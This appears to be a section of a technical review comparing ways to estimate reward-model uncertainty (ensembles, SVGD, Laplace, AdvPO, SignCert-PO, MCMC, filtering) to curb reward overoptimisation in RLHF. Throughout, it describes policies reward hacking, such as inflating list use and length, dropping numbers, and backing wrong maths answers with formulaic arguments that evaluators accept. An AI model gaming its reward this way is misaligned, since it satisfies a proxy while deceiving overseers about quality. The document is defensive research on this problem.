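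The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more in how they scored the policy's outputs. Given the same 64 summaries, two models scored the same one highest 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 26% of the time if they came from different runs.

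The reward model that chose the summary scored it 2.2 points above an average one. Other models from the same pretraining run (as in a finetune ensemble) gave it 89% of that lead, and models from different runs (as in a pretrain ensemble) gave it 76%. A finetune ensemble would therefore have revealed less than half as much of the exaggeration as a pretrain ensemble, 11% of the lead compared with 24%.

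The extra diversity improved the results. With best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, the largest single reward models produced a win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. Averaging a finetune ensemble raised this to 87.3%, and averaging a pretrain ensemble to 90.0%. With best-of-32 sampling on helpful dialogue, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, in the same order. A larger T5 reward model was the judge in both cases.

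Reinforcement learning optimised harder against the reward models. The table shows the reward that the larger T5 model gave on helpful dialogue when the smallest T5 models were the proxies. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
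| Finetune ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Reward falls in all five rows at the loosest setting, so the ensembles delayed overoptimisation without stopping it. The pretrain ensemble's mean held up best. Penalising disagreement helped the finetune ensemble at the two looser settings but hurt the pretrain ensemble at all three. These figures have no margins of error, but the best-of-n results also give little support to the penalty, since the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. With 3-billion-parameter proxies, the decline almost disappeared. Even with a coefficient of 0.01, the pretrain ensemble's mean reached a reward of 2.65, while a single reward model reached 2.25.

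Eisenstein and colleagues then found reward hacks in the outputs that the pretrain ensembles had not prevented. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After training on the ensemble, about 50% of responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but the summaries less useful.

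They attribute this to all the reward models extrapolating in the same wrong direction, which left too little disagreement to reveal the problem. Their plots of these hacks use the ensemble's mean, so the plots don't directly show how a penalty would have affected the outputs. When used alone, three of the five reward models led to about as many lists as the ensemble did. If the other two rewarded lists less, a penalty might have reduced the number of lists somewhat.

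### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Coste and colleagues conclude that conservative ensembles can effectively counter overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. A difference in diversity alone can't explain the disagreement, because Coste and colleagues, who were more optimistic, used the less diverse kind of ensemble.

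The choice of gold reward probably explains more. In the first study, the same gold model provided the labels and judged the results. The proxies could go wrong because of random label noise, too little data or too little capacity, but they couldn't be penalised for learning a systematic bias of human annotators. If the gold model had overvalued lists, a policy that filled its answers with lists would have counted as a success. Ensembles are well suited to reducing errors that vary with the random seed, and their advantage was largest when the labels were noisy.

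The second study trained its reward models on human choices, which could give them systematic biases, and the researchers looked for odd outputs by hand. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the proxy reward models, so it could share their mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons. When judged by PaLM 2 rather than T5, more of the policies got worse as they moved away from the starting point.

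The studies also differed in how far they optimised their policies. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold reward over runs of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient, and they point out that a policy in the middle of a run may not yet have found the highest proxy reward available at its distance from the initial policy, so it may not have fully exploited the reward model. Longer training probably explains part of the difference in the reinforcement learning results. It can't explain the difference in the best-of-n results, because there the more optimistic study, by Coste and colleagues, optimised further (8.4 nats, compared with at most 3.2).

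### An ensemble trained to be diverse

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, come closest to testing repulsion between reward models. They noticed that LoRA adapters on one backbone gave poor uncertainty estimates and suspected that the adapters were too similar, so they added a diversity term to the training objective.

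Each adapter multiplies its input by a matrix $\mathbf A_k$ with $r$ rows, and then by a second matrix $\mathbf B_k$. They stack the first matrices of all $n$ adapters into one tall matrix $\mathbf A$ with $nr$ rows and reward a high value of

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf A\rVert_*}{\lVert \mathbf A\rVert_F} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of $\mathbf A$, which measure how strongly its rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The numerator is called the nuclear norm. It serves as a smooth substitute for the number of independent directions, which is hard to optimise, and the denominator stops the adapters from raising the score simply by growing. The ratio is highest when all the rows are perpendicular and equally long. For five adapters of rank 16, each with perpendicular rows of equal length, it is $\sqrt{16} = 4$ if the adapters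 are identical and $\sqrt{80} \approx 8.9$ if they have no direction in common.

Like the diversity term, SVGD pushes reward models apart during training, but only SVGD is designed to make them approximate the posterior. In the objective with the diversity term, the Bradley–Terry part applies to the members' average reward, so an individual member can fit the comparisons badly if the others make up for it.

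The flattery example shows how the diversity term can give an ensemble the wrong spread. Suppose an ensemble has two members, each with one weight for quality and one for flattery, and the comparisons fix the average weights at 1 and 0.3. If we apply the diversity term directly to these weights, it is highest when the members are (0.7, 1.3) and (1.3, −0.7), which are perpendicular and equally long. The flattery weights then have a standard deviation of 1, which is close to the posterior's 0.9 only by coincidence. The quality weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with the posterior's 0.07. A million comparisons with the same averages would give the same two members, although the posterior would be far narrower.

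The term also ignores the second matrix in each adapter. Two adapters with the same first matrix can give quite different rewards, and two with perpendicular first matrices can give similar ones. Choosing between a kernel on weights and a kernel on rewards raises the same problem.

Zhai and colleagues tested ensembles of five adapters on two tasks. For Reddit summaries, the policy had 1.3 billion parameters and the reward model about 350 million, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the comparisons. For helpful dialogue, the policy and the reward model were both 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The labels came from people, and the gold reward came from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a wider set of preferences.

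| Reward model | Accuracy, Reddit summaries | Accuracy, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Five LoRA adapters | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Five LoRA adapters with the diversity term | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The diversity term made little difference to accuracy. The study also reports calibration errors, all between 0.48 and 0.52, but these are probably a poor guide to uncertainty. The method appears to group comparisons by the preferred response's reward minus the other response's reward. The reward model is therefore right about nearly every pair in some groups and wrong about nearly every pair in others, which would make errors close to 0.5 almost unavoidable.

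The diversity term had a clearer effect on how disagreement grew as the policy moved. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose steeply over the first 50 nats, when many responses were still good, so it did not distinguish them well from the overoptimised responses that appeared between 50 and 100 nats. With the diversity term, disagreement rose more gradually, which makes a penalty more likely to take effect at the right time.

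A policy trained on the mean reward of the diverse ensemble, with no penalty for disagreement, still overoptimised badly on Reddit summaries. Subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from the reward eliminated the decline in gold reward in an experiment with four seeds. The complete method also beat ordinary RLHF on both tasks, although the RLHF baseline used a single fully fine-tuned reward model. The experiments did not include a policy trained with the same penalty on an ordinary LoRA ensemble, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from pushing the adapters apart. That comparison would have been the most useful for predicting the effect of SVGD.

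### Later tests

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, used newer though not much larger models, and their results are less favourable to the disagreement penalty. In a setup close to that of Coste and colleagues, they tested the mean, the variance penalty and the minimum on ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models. Their own method trains one reward model with several expert blocks, then merges the blocks into an ordinary network. GPT-4.1 nano compared the resulting policies. The policy from the best merged model beat the one trained on the ensemble's mean by 22.0% to 17.6%, with ties in the rest. It led by more against the variance penalty (23.9% to 13.7%) and the minimum (28.3% to 11.5%). A second version of the merged model lost to the mean but beat the other two ensemble rules.

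This suggests that the mean was the best of the three ensemble rules, the reverse of the earlier ranking. However, the reward models were very weak. A single model picked the preferred response in only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing, and the ensembles did so in about 55%. Scoring responses with four reward models also took four times as long as using one.

Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) need only as much compute for scoring as a single reward model. The developer trains several reward models from the same initial network, with different settings, and averages their weights into one network. This leaves no disagreement between models to penalise. WARM did worse than the better merged models in Fu and Xue's test. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that WARM gave no protection when the preference data tied an unwanted bias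 to quality. Averaging the weights of SVGD particles would probably work poorly, since repulsion can move them too far apart for their average to be a good reward model.

In theory, a larger ensemble should help, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives a rate at which the ensemble's average approaches the true reward. In practice, the benefit of extra members can run out quickly because their errors overlap. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* measured this overlap among real reward models and found that four of them were equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. If further members overlapped to the same degree, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent models.

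The same study used panels of reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The rule for combining scores hardly mattered, as panels chose correctly on 10.0% of the problems with the mean and on 10.8%, one problem more, with either the minimum or the uncertainty penalty. The test was not sensitive, because the model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time.

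Using different model families doesn't always prevent overoptimisation either. Wang and colleagues' Qwen and Llama proxies failed in different ways, which suggested that combining families could help. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried such a combination in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They used four language models from different families, one of them the policy itself, to estimate the probability that each answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities. Accuracy rose at first, but late in training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator. The policy had learned to support wrong answers with formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

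Averaging log-probabilities is already somewhat conservative. If three evaluators give an answer a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The collapse happened anyway, which suggests that errors were widely shared among the evaluators. When the evaluators could see the correct answer in 1% of prompts, accuracy declined only slightly. These evaluators were general language models answering a question, not reward models fitted to comparisons, so the result may not carry over directly.

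### What this record predicts for SVGD

SVGD should help where the members of an ensemble were too similar. The gap between finetune and pretrain ensembles roughly indicates how much it could help. That gap was 2.7 percentage points of win rate in the best-of-64 test with the largest reward models, and the difference between a reward of 0.04 and one of 1.22 in the hardest reinforcement learning test. Repulsion between adapters takes much less compute than pretraining five networks, so even half of that gain would be worthwhile.

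It's uncertain whether repulsion can produce the kind of diversity that separate pretraining runs do. Those runs give networks different internal features, whereas SVGD adapters all start from the same ones. In the image-classifier tests, SVGD with a kernel on weights produced about as much disagreement on unfamiliar inputs as an ordinary ensemble, so using it for reward models would probably bring little improvement. A kernel that compares rewards on unusual responses is more likely to help. Averaging the particles is also unlikely to be enough to limit overoptimisation, since the deliberately diverse LoRA ensemble still needed a penalty.

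SVGD should not help with errors that arise from what the ensemble members have in common. Separately pretrained reward models learned to give lists higher scores, even though lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Those models shared an architecture, pretraining corpus and preference data. SVGD particles would share all of these, as well as the same pretrained weights.

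## How does SVGD compare with other ways to estimate reward uncertainty?

Unlike an ordinary ensemble, SVGD is designed to approximate the posterior. Several other methods approximate the posterior, or something like it, with one trained reward model instead of many. Some of these methods, unlike SVGD, have been tested directly against overoptimisation.

### A normal distribution around one fitted model

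The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the fitted reward model. Its covariance $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the log-posterior's negative second derivative at that point. This calculation gave the standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.9 in the quality and flattery example, and it took one fit and one matrix inverse. Two SVGD particles differ in only one direction, so they can't reproduce both standard deviations.

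For a deep network, the method also treats the reward as linear in the parameters near the fitted values $\hat\theta$. The variance of a response's reward is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)] \approx J^\top \Sigma\, J, \qquad J = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big|_{\theta=\hat\theta}$$

$\Sigma$ keeps the prior's variance in directions that the comparisons leave undetermined, so the rank limit on a set of n particles doesn't apply. But a normal distribution has one peak, so the method can't represent a second, quite different reward model that fits the data equally well. Scoring each response also requires the gradient $J$, which takes a backward pass as well as a forward one. The full covariance for 8.4 million adapter parameters would have about 70 trillion entries, so any practical version has to simplify it.

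Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters. Their proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With the ordinary proxy, the gold reward eventually declined as n increased. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace variance or standard deviation from the proxy reward led to considerably higher gold reward at high n. An ordinary ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and an ensemble with a Laplace penalty did better still.

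The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give numbers for the size of the gains. Its conclusion also states that the method achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the paper contains no reinforcement learning results for the method.

Yang and colleagues' method of combining the two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble is also questionable. They use the variance of an average of independent estimates, which ignores disagreement between the members' fitted rewards. If two members score a response 0 and 4, each with a Laplace variance of 1, this formula gives a variance of 0.5. Treating the two members as equally plausible reward models gives a variance of 5.

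### Uncertainty in the last layer only

Freezing the backbone makes the calculation much easier because the reward is then exactly linear in the scoring layer's weights. The covariance for 4,096 weights takes up 67 MB. Computing one response's variance adds about 17 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of those in the usual forward pass.

AdvPO, whose adversary chooses one scoring layer for the whole policy, uses a version of this idea. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty of a response with last-layer features $e$ as

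$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M_D^{-1} e}, \qquad M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(e_i^+ e_i^{+\top} + e_i^- e_i^{-\top}\big)$$

where $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ are the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $b$ sets the size of the region the adversary can search. If $g$ is the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference responses, the adversary lowers the policy's estimated lead by $b\sqrt{g^\top M_D^{-1} g}$.

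This matrix adds up the features of individual responses, whereas comparisons only provide evidence about differences between responses. Suppose every response in the flattery example contains about one unit of flattery, and the two responses in each pair have quality scores of 0.5 and −0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, $M_D$ implies an uncertainty of $0.022b$ for the flattery weight and $0.045b$ for the quality weight. The flattery weight would appear more certain than the quality weight, although the comparisons provide almost no evidence about it. Zhang and colleagues derive their formula from a theorem that bounds the reward model's error, but the bound can't hold in general, because it keeps shrinking as comparisons are added, even for features that both responses in every pair share. $M_D$ is better interpreted as measuring how unfamiliar a response is.

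Even so, unfamiliarity can be a useful warning. In a gold-reward experiment with 7-billion-parameter policies and proxies, Zhang and colleagues compared the uncertainty with the gap between proxy and gold reward during training. The correlation was 0.98 on assistant dialogue and 0.99 on Reddit summaries. When they used the variance across three 7-billion-parameter reward models instead, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.91. With three 3-billion-parameter models, they were 0.79 and −0.59, and adding two more of these smaller models didn't fix the poor result on summaries. The high correlations are probably due to both quantities rising during training, so they don't show that the method can identify the bad responses within a batch.

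A Gaussian process (a Bayesian model of functions) on the same features performed similarly on dialogue. On summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

The main test used reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts differed or it declared a tie. AdvPO beat ordinary PPO on 31% of dialogue prompts and lost on 20%. On summaries, it won 75% and lost 18%. It also beat PPO with a penalty based on the variance across three 7-billion-parameter reward models, by 29% to 22% on dialogue and 60% to 33% on summaries.

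Much of the gain on summaries came from the reference responses, which give the policy extra information. When PPO was given the same reference responses, AdvPO's lead on summaries shrank to 55% against 39%. The comparison used only 100 summary prompts and 200 dialogue prompts, so chance could plausibly explain AdvPO's lead over this version of PPO on either dataset alone, though probably not on both.

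### Perturbing one reward model

Another option is to ask how easily a small change to the reward model would change the policy's update, without estimating a posterior at all. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for a variant of GRPO, in which a response's advantage $A_j$ is its reward minus the average for its group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If $h_j$ is the response's last-layer features and $\bar h$ the group average, the smallest change to the scoring weights that would flip the sign of the advantage has length

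$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and features at a distance of 1 from the group average, an advantage of 2 becomes 1.5, while an advantage of 0.2 becomes −0.3. Training therefore makes the second response less likely, although it was slightly above average. The method sets $\epsilon$ to reverse the sign of a fixed share of the advantages in each batch. This share was 40% in the runs with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

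The method needs only one reward model and none of the comparisons used to train that model. A training step took 7.5 seconds with this method, the same as with ordinary training, and 10.9 seconds with AdvPO. Ono and colleagues compared six combinations of policy and task, with policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They measured how often the gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one.

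SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six. Its largest advantage was on Reddit summaries with the Pythia model, where it reached 60%, compared with 47% for AdvPO, 21% for ordinary training and 6% for a variance penalty based on three reward models. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, SignCert-PO reached 91%, AdvPO and ordinary training each reached 90%, and the variance penalty reached 82%.

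The variance penalty's poor results differ from those of most earlier ensemble experiments. This may be partly because each ensemble member was smaller than the single reward model used by the other methods, to keep the total size similar. However, larger members didn't help the Pythia policy either. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

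$\Delta_j$ is an incomplete estimate of epistemic uncertainty because it depends only on the fitted weights and the responses, not on how much evidence supports those weights. In the flattery example, maximum likelihood gave flattery a weight of 1.5 and quality a weight of about 1. A response that differs from its group only in flattery would have $\Delta_j = 1.5$, and one that differs only in quality would have $\Delta_j = 1$. The method would therefore reduce the reward for quality more than the reward for flattery.

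Dropout has a similar weakness. It repeatedly sets a random selection of a network's features to zero, rescores the response each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. Suppose the fitted weights are 1.0 for quality and 0.3 for flattery, and dropout removes each feature 10% of the time, rescaling the rest to keep the average unchanged. One unit of quality then has a standard deviation of 0.33 and one unit of flattery 0.10. Quality again gets the larger uncertainty when it should get the smaller, and more comparisons wouldn't narrow either spread unless they changed the weights. In a deep network the features overlap and dropout affects training too, so the result could be better, but the method still doesn't tie the spread to the amount of data.

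### Sampling and filtering

Markov chain Monte Carlo is the most direct way to get the correct spread. The Atari studies described earlier ran a random walk over the last layer's weights. Langevin dynamics is a related method that can use the reward model's gradients. Each step follows the log-posterior gradient and adds normal noise $\xi$ with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\theta' = \theta + \epsilon\,\nabla\log p(\theta\mid D) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi$$

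With small enough steps, the chain visits parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Draws far apart in the chain don't suffer from variance collapse, because there is no kernel or repulsion to balance.

The chain moves slowly. In the flattery example, the step size can't be much larger than 1/198, or the quality weight becomes unstable. The flattery weight has a precision of only 1.24, so its value stays correlated with earlier values for about 160 steps. The difference in precision is likely to be far larger in a deep network. The chain may also stay near one peak of the posterior for a very long time. Scoring a response with n saved draws takes as much compute as scoring it with n SVGD particles.

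Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compare last-layer MCMC with a much faster method, PreferenceEKF. It restricts the network's parameters to a subspace with 200 dimensions:

$$\theta = \mathbf{A}z + \theta_*$$

Here $\theta_*$ is the result of a short initial training run, and the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ contains the main directions in which the parameters moved during that run. An extended Kalman filter then keeps a normal distribution over $z$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and updates it after each comparison. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the first response wins, $G$ its gradient with respect to $z$ and $V$ the variance of the label noise. If $y$ is 1 when the first response wins and 0 otherwise, the standard update is

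$$K = \frac{\Sigma\, G}{G^\top\Sigma\, G + V}, \qquad \mu' = \mu + K(y-p), \qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - K G^\top \Sigma$$

Suppose the flattery weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two responses differ only by one unit of flattery. Then $p = 0.5$ and $G = 0.25$. Setting $V = p(1-p) = 0.25$, the variance of a fair coin flip, gives $K = 0.8$. If the more flattering response wins, the mean rises to 0.4 and the variance falls to 0.8. The filter never has to process that comparison again, which would be convenient for a developer who keeps collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses.

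Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences at least as well as a five-member ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC. It was roughly five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as MCMC, which needed more than a thousand steps after every new comparison. On one task, it had the lowest calibration error, although the ensemble scored better on another measure of probability forecasts. Policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed about equally well.

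These networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of language models. They leave reward hacking to future work.

The choice of subspace could also be a problem for a conservative reward, because training moves the parameters mostly in directions that the data determine. In the flattery example, the main direction would be almost entirely quality, so a filter restricted to it would show almost no uncertainty about flattery. Random directions avoid this bias, and in a test on one task they eventually matched or beat the training directions as the number of dimensions increased.

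### Sparse, non-negative rewards

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* changes the reward model itself. The reward is a sum over hidden factors,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k a_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

where $a_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in the response and $\Phi_k$ is its weight across the whole dataset. Neither can be negative, and their priors favour values near zero, so the model should rely on a small number of factors. The network outputs a Weibull distribution for each $a_k$, and training also fits one for each $\Phi_k$. The objective rewards fitting the comparisons and charges for moving these distributions away from the priors.

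The method improved accuracy more than ensembling. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on the same kind of data rose from 68.8% to 74.2%, while an ensemble reached 69.9%. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 83.6%, compared with 72.2% for the ensemble. On a benchmark that pairs good responses with longer, better-formatted bad ones, the method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12.

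The evidence on overoptimisation is weaker. The paper reports that an ordinary reward model's choices under best-of-n sampling got worse as n grew, while the new model's stayed in line with the gold reward. It also describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO. In a blind test on 50 prompts, two experts preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original model 31%. This shows that the training helped, but not how the policy would have performed under much stronger optimisation.

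The paper describes no penalty for uncertainty in that experiment, so the benefit probably came from better factors rather than caution. If so, the method could complement SVGD. It also uses simple distributions around a single solution, so it can't represent two different sets of factors that explain the comparisons equally well.

### The most systematic comparison

*RewardUQ* compares four methods using the same data and evaluation. The first trains 20 small scoring networks on top of a frozen language model. The second is an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters. The third applies 20 random dropout masks to a policy that was trained by direct preference optimisation and therefore implies a reward for each response. The fourth, called the Bayesian linear head, is a Laplace approximation for a linear scoring layer. None of the four is a particle method, so the rankings give only indirect evidence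 about SVGD.

Each method gives a response a reward and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The study then measures how often each method is confident and right (CT) and how often it is confident and wrong (CF), as shares of all comparisons. With $w$ for overall accuracy, the ranking score is

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w+0.2(1-w)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w)+0.2w}$$

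Two further metrics measure calibration. One is the usual gap between predicted and actual preference rates. The other checks whether the actual rate falls outside the predicted bounds, so a method can do well on it just by making its intervals very wide. The ranking score counteracts this by rewarding confident correct predictions.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the 20 scoring networks beat it when trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from models already trained on 26 million comparisons gave much better results than starting from general-purpose Qwen models, especially for the two methods that freeze the backbone. With a general-purpose backbone, both did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the features. Larger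 models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

The ranking score may explain part of this pattern, because a more accurate starting model can raise it more than a better uncertainty estimate can. A reward model that is right 80% of the time and reports no uncertainty scores 0.40. Adding intervals that flag half of its errors and a quarter of its correct predictions raises the score to 0.44. Raising its accuracy to 90% instead raises the score to 0.62.

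The intervals also ignore correlations between responses, so they can overlap even when all ensemble members agree on which response is better. The study reduces this problem with the same centring term that Eisenstein and colleagues added to their training loss. However, it tests the reward models on a fixed benchmark and trains no policies against them, which is a more basic limitation for our purposes.

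An ensemble of anchored networks may be a strong alternative to SVGD. Anchoring adds a term to the loss that pulls each network's weights towards its own random starting point, and the best settings found for the scoring networks included it for eight of the ten base models. In the flattery example, members anchored to independent draws from the prior would have a standard deviation of 0.81 for flattery, close to the correct 0.9, whereas an ordinary ensemble's would be zero. Their standard deviation for quality would be too low, at 0.005 instead of 0.07, but training each member on a different random resample of the comparisons would largely correct that. The members don't interact, so their spread doesn't collapse as the number of parameters grows, and a developer can train them one at a time.

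### When would SVGD be worth the extra compute?

The table compares the methods for a reward model built on a large language model. A "pass" is one run of the backbone on one response, and training compute excludes any pretraining.

| Method | What it approximates | Several modes? | Training | Scoring a response | Evidence against overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVGD over n LoRA adapters | Posterior over adapters | Yes | n adapters, trained together | n passes | None |
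| Deep ensemble of n networks | No explicit target | Yes | n reward models | n passes | Reduces it in most tests, but doesn't eliminate it |
| Laplace on a LoRA adapter | Normal distribution around one fit | No | One adapter, plus curvature | One forward and one backward pass | Best-of-n with a 70-million-parameter proxy |
| Bayesian linear head | Normal distribution over scoring weights | No | One scoring layer, plus a matrix | One pass | None in *RewardUQ* |
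| AdvPO | Region of plausible scoring weights | No | One reward model, plus a matrix | One pass | Policy training with 7-billion-parameter models |
| Dropout before the last layer | Spread under random masks | No | One model | One pass, plus n output layers | None in *RewardUQ* |
| MCMC on the last layer | Posterior over scoring weights | Yes, but only with fixed features | One model, then a long chain | One pass | Mixed results on Atari |
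| PreferenceEKF | Normal distribution in a subspace | No | Short initial run, then one update per comparison | n passes for n samples | None |
| Non-negative reward model | Distributions over sparse factors | No | One reward model | One pass | Best-of-n, and PPO with an 8-billion-parameter policy |
| SignCert-PO | Sensitivity to changes in scoring weights | No | Nothing extra | One pass | Best in five of six policy-training tests |

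If the backbone is frozen and the scoring layer is linear, a Gaussian is the better choice. With a normal prior, the log-posterior has only one peak, so SVGD's ability to represent several gives no advantage. The Gaussian also covers all 4,096 directions, which a few SVGD particles can't. Its precision matrix should use the differences between responses, weighted by $p(1-p)$. *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights to save computation. In the flattery example, omitting them would reduce the standard deviation from 0.9 to 0.67 for flattery and from 0.07 to 0.03 for quality.

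A last-layer Gaussian would probably be enough for a developer who starts from a strong reward model and expects only moderate optimisation. It mainly requires the frozen features to represent whatever the policy might exploit. The developer can check this for known problems by testing whether a linear layer on those features can predict length, flattery or the number of lists in a response.

SVGD is more attractive when the features are uncertain. Two sets of features might fit the comparisons equally well but give different rewards to unusual responses, as may have happened with the Qwen and Llama proxies described earlier. A Gaussian around one of these solutions does not cover the other. SVGD over adapters might find both, if a single backbone can support them and the kernel compares rewards on unusual responses. Scoring each response would still take n passes, so this makes more sense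 for an expensive training run where a reward failure would have serious consequences than for routine fine-tuning.

The two approaches can also be combined by making each SVGD particle an adapter with its own last-layer Gaussian. The total variance would be the average of the Gaussians' variances plus the variance of the particles' mean rewards. The Gaussians would add uncertainty in the directions the particles miss. Stein mixture inference does much the same, but it needs repeated draws through the backbone. Nobody appears to have tested the combination on reward models.

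An anchored ensemble of the same size uses a similar amount of compute to SVGD and needs no kernel. Even where several particles are useful, SVGD would be worth the added complexity only if its repulsion produced more informative disagreement about the policy's responses than random anchors did.

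## Could a policy still exploit errors that every particle shares?

Yes, a policy could exploit shared errors even if the particles represented the posterior exactly. All the particles depend on the same labels, the same Bradley–Terry model and usually the same pretrained network. If one of these distorts every particle's rewards in the same way, the distortion adds no disagreement between particles, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't discourage the policy from exploiting it.

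### From disagreement to error

The case for penalising disagreement rests on four premises:

1. The annotators' choices reflect the quality that the developer wants.
2. The Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how differences in quality lead to choices.
3. The prior gives reasonable probability to the true reward function.
4. Agreement between particles is still a sign of accuracy after a policy has searched for responses with high, undisputed rewards.

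If the labels, the Bradley–Terry model and the prior are all correct, the true reward function is like one more draw from the posterior. In the flattery example, the particles' weights on flattery have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, and the true weight is equally uncertain. The distance between particles then shows how far each is likely to be from the true reward function.

In that case, the premise about searching follows automatically, because policy training uses only the posterior, which already takes every comparison into account. If the exact posterior mean puts a policy 2 points above the reference model, the true gain also averages 2 points over the reward functions in the posterior. The gain is negative for some of those functions, so a developer might still want a penalty. A small set of particles lacks this protection, because a policy can move in directions where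 the particles happen to agree.

### What averaging and penalties leave behind

Suppose now that the particles share an error. Let the reward that particle $k$ gives a response be

$$r_k = r^* + b + \varepsilon_k$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the shared error, and the $\varepsilon_k$ are independent errors with mean zero and variance $s^2$. For $n$ particles with mean $\hat\mu$ and sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$,

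$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu - r^*)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = s^2$$

With a shared error of $b = 1$ and a variance of $s^2 = 1$ across particles, the mean squared error is 2 for one reward model, 1.1 for ten and 1 for an unlimited number. The variance doesn't depend on $b$, because $b$ cancels when we subtract one particle's reward from another's. The average reward under the variance penalty is therefore $r^* + b - \lambda s^2$, which still includes all of the shared error.

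The minimum and the entropic reward have the same weakness, since adding a shared error $b$ to every particle's reward adds $b$ to the result. RAPO divides rewards by their variance $s^2$, which turns $b$ into $b/s^2$, so a shared error has the most influence where the particles agree. Centring removes $b$ only if $b$ is the same for every response to a prompt.

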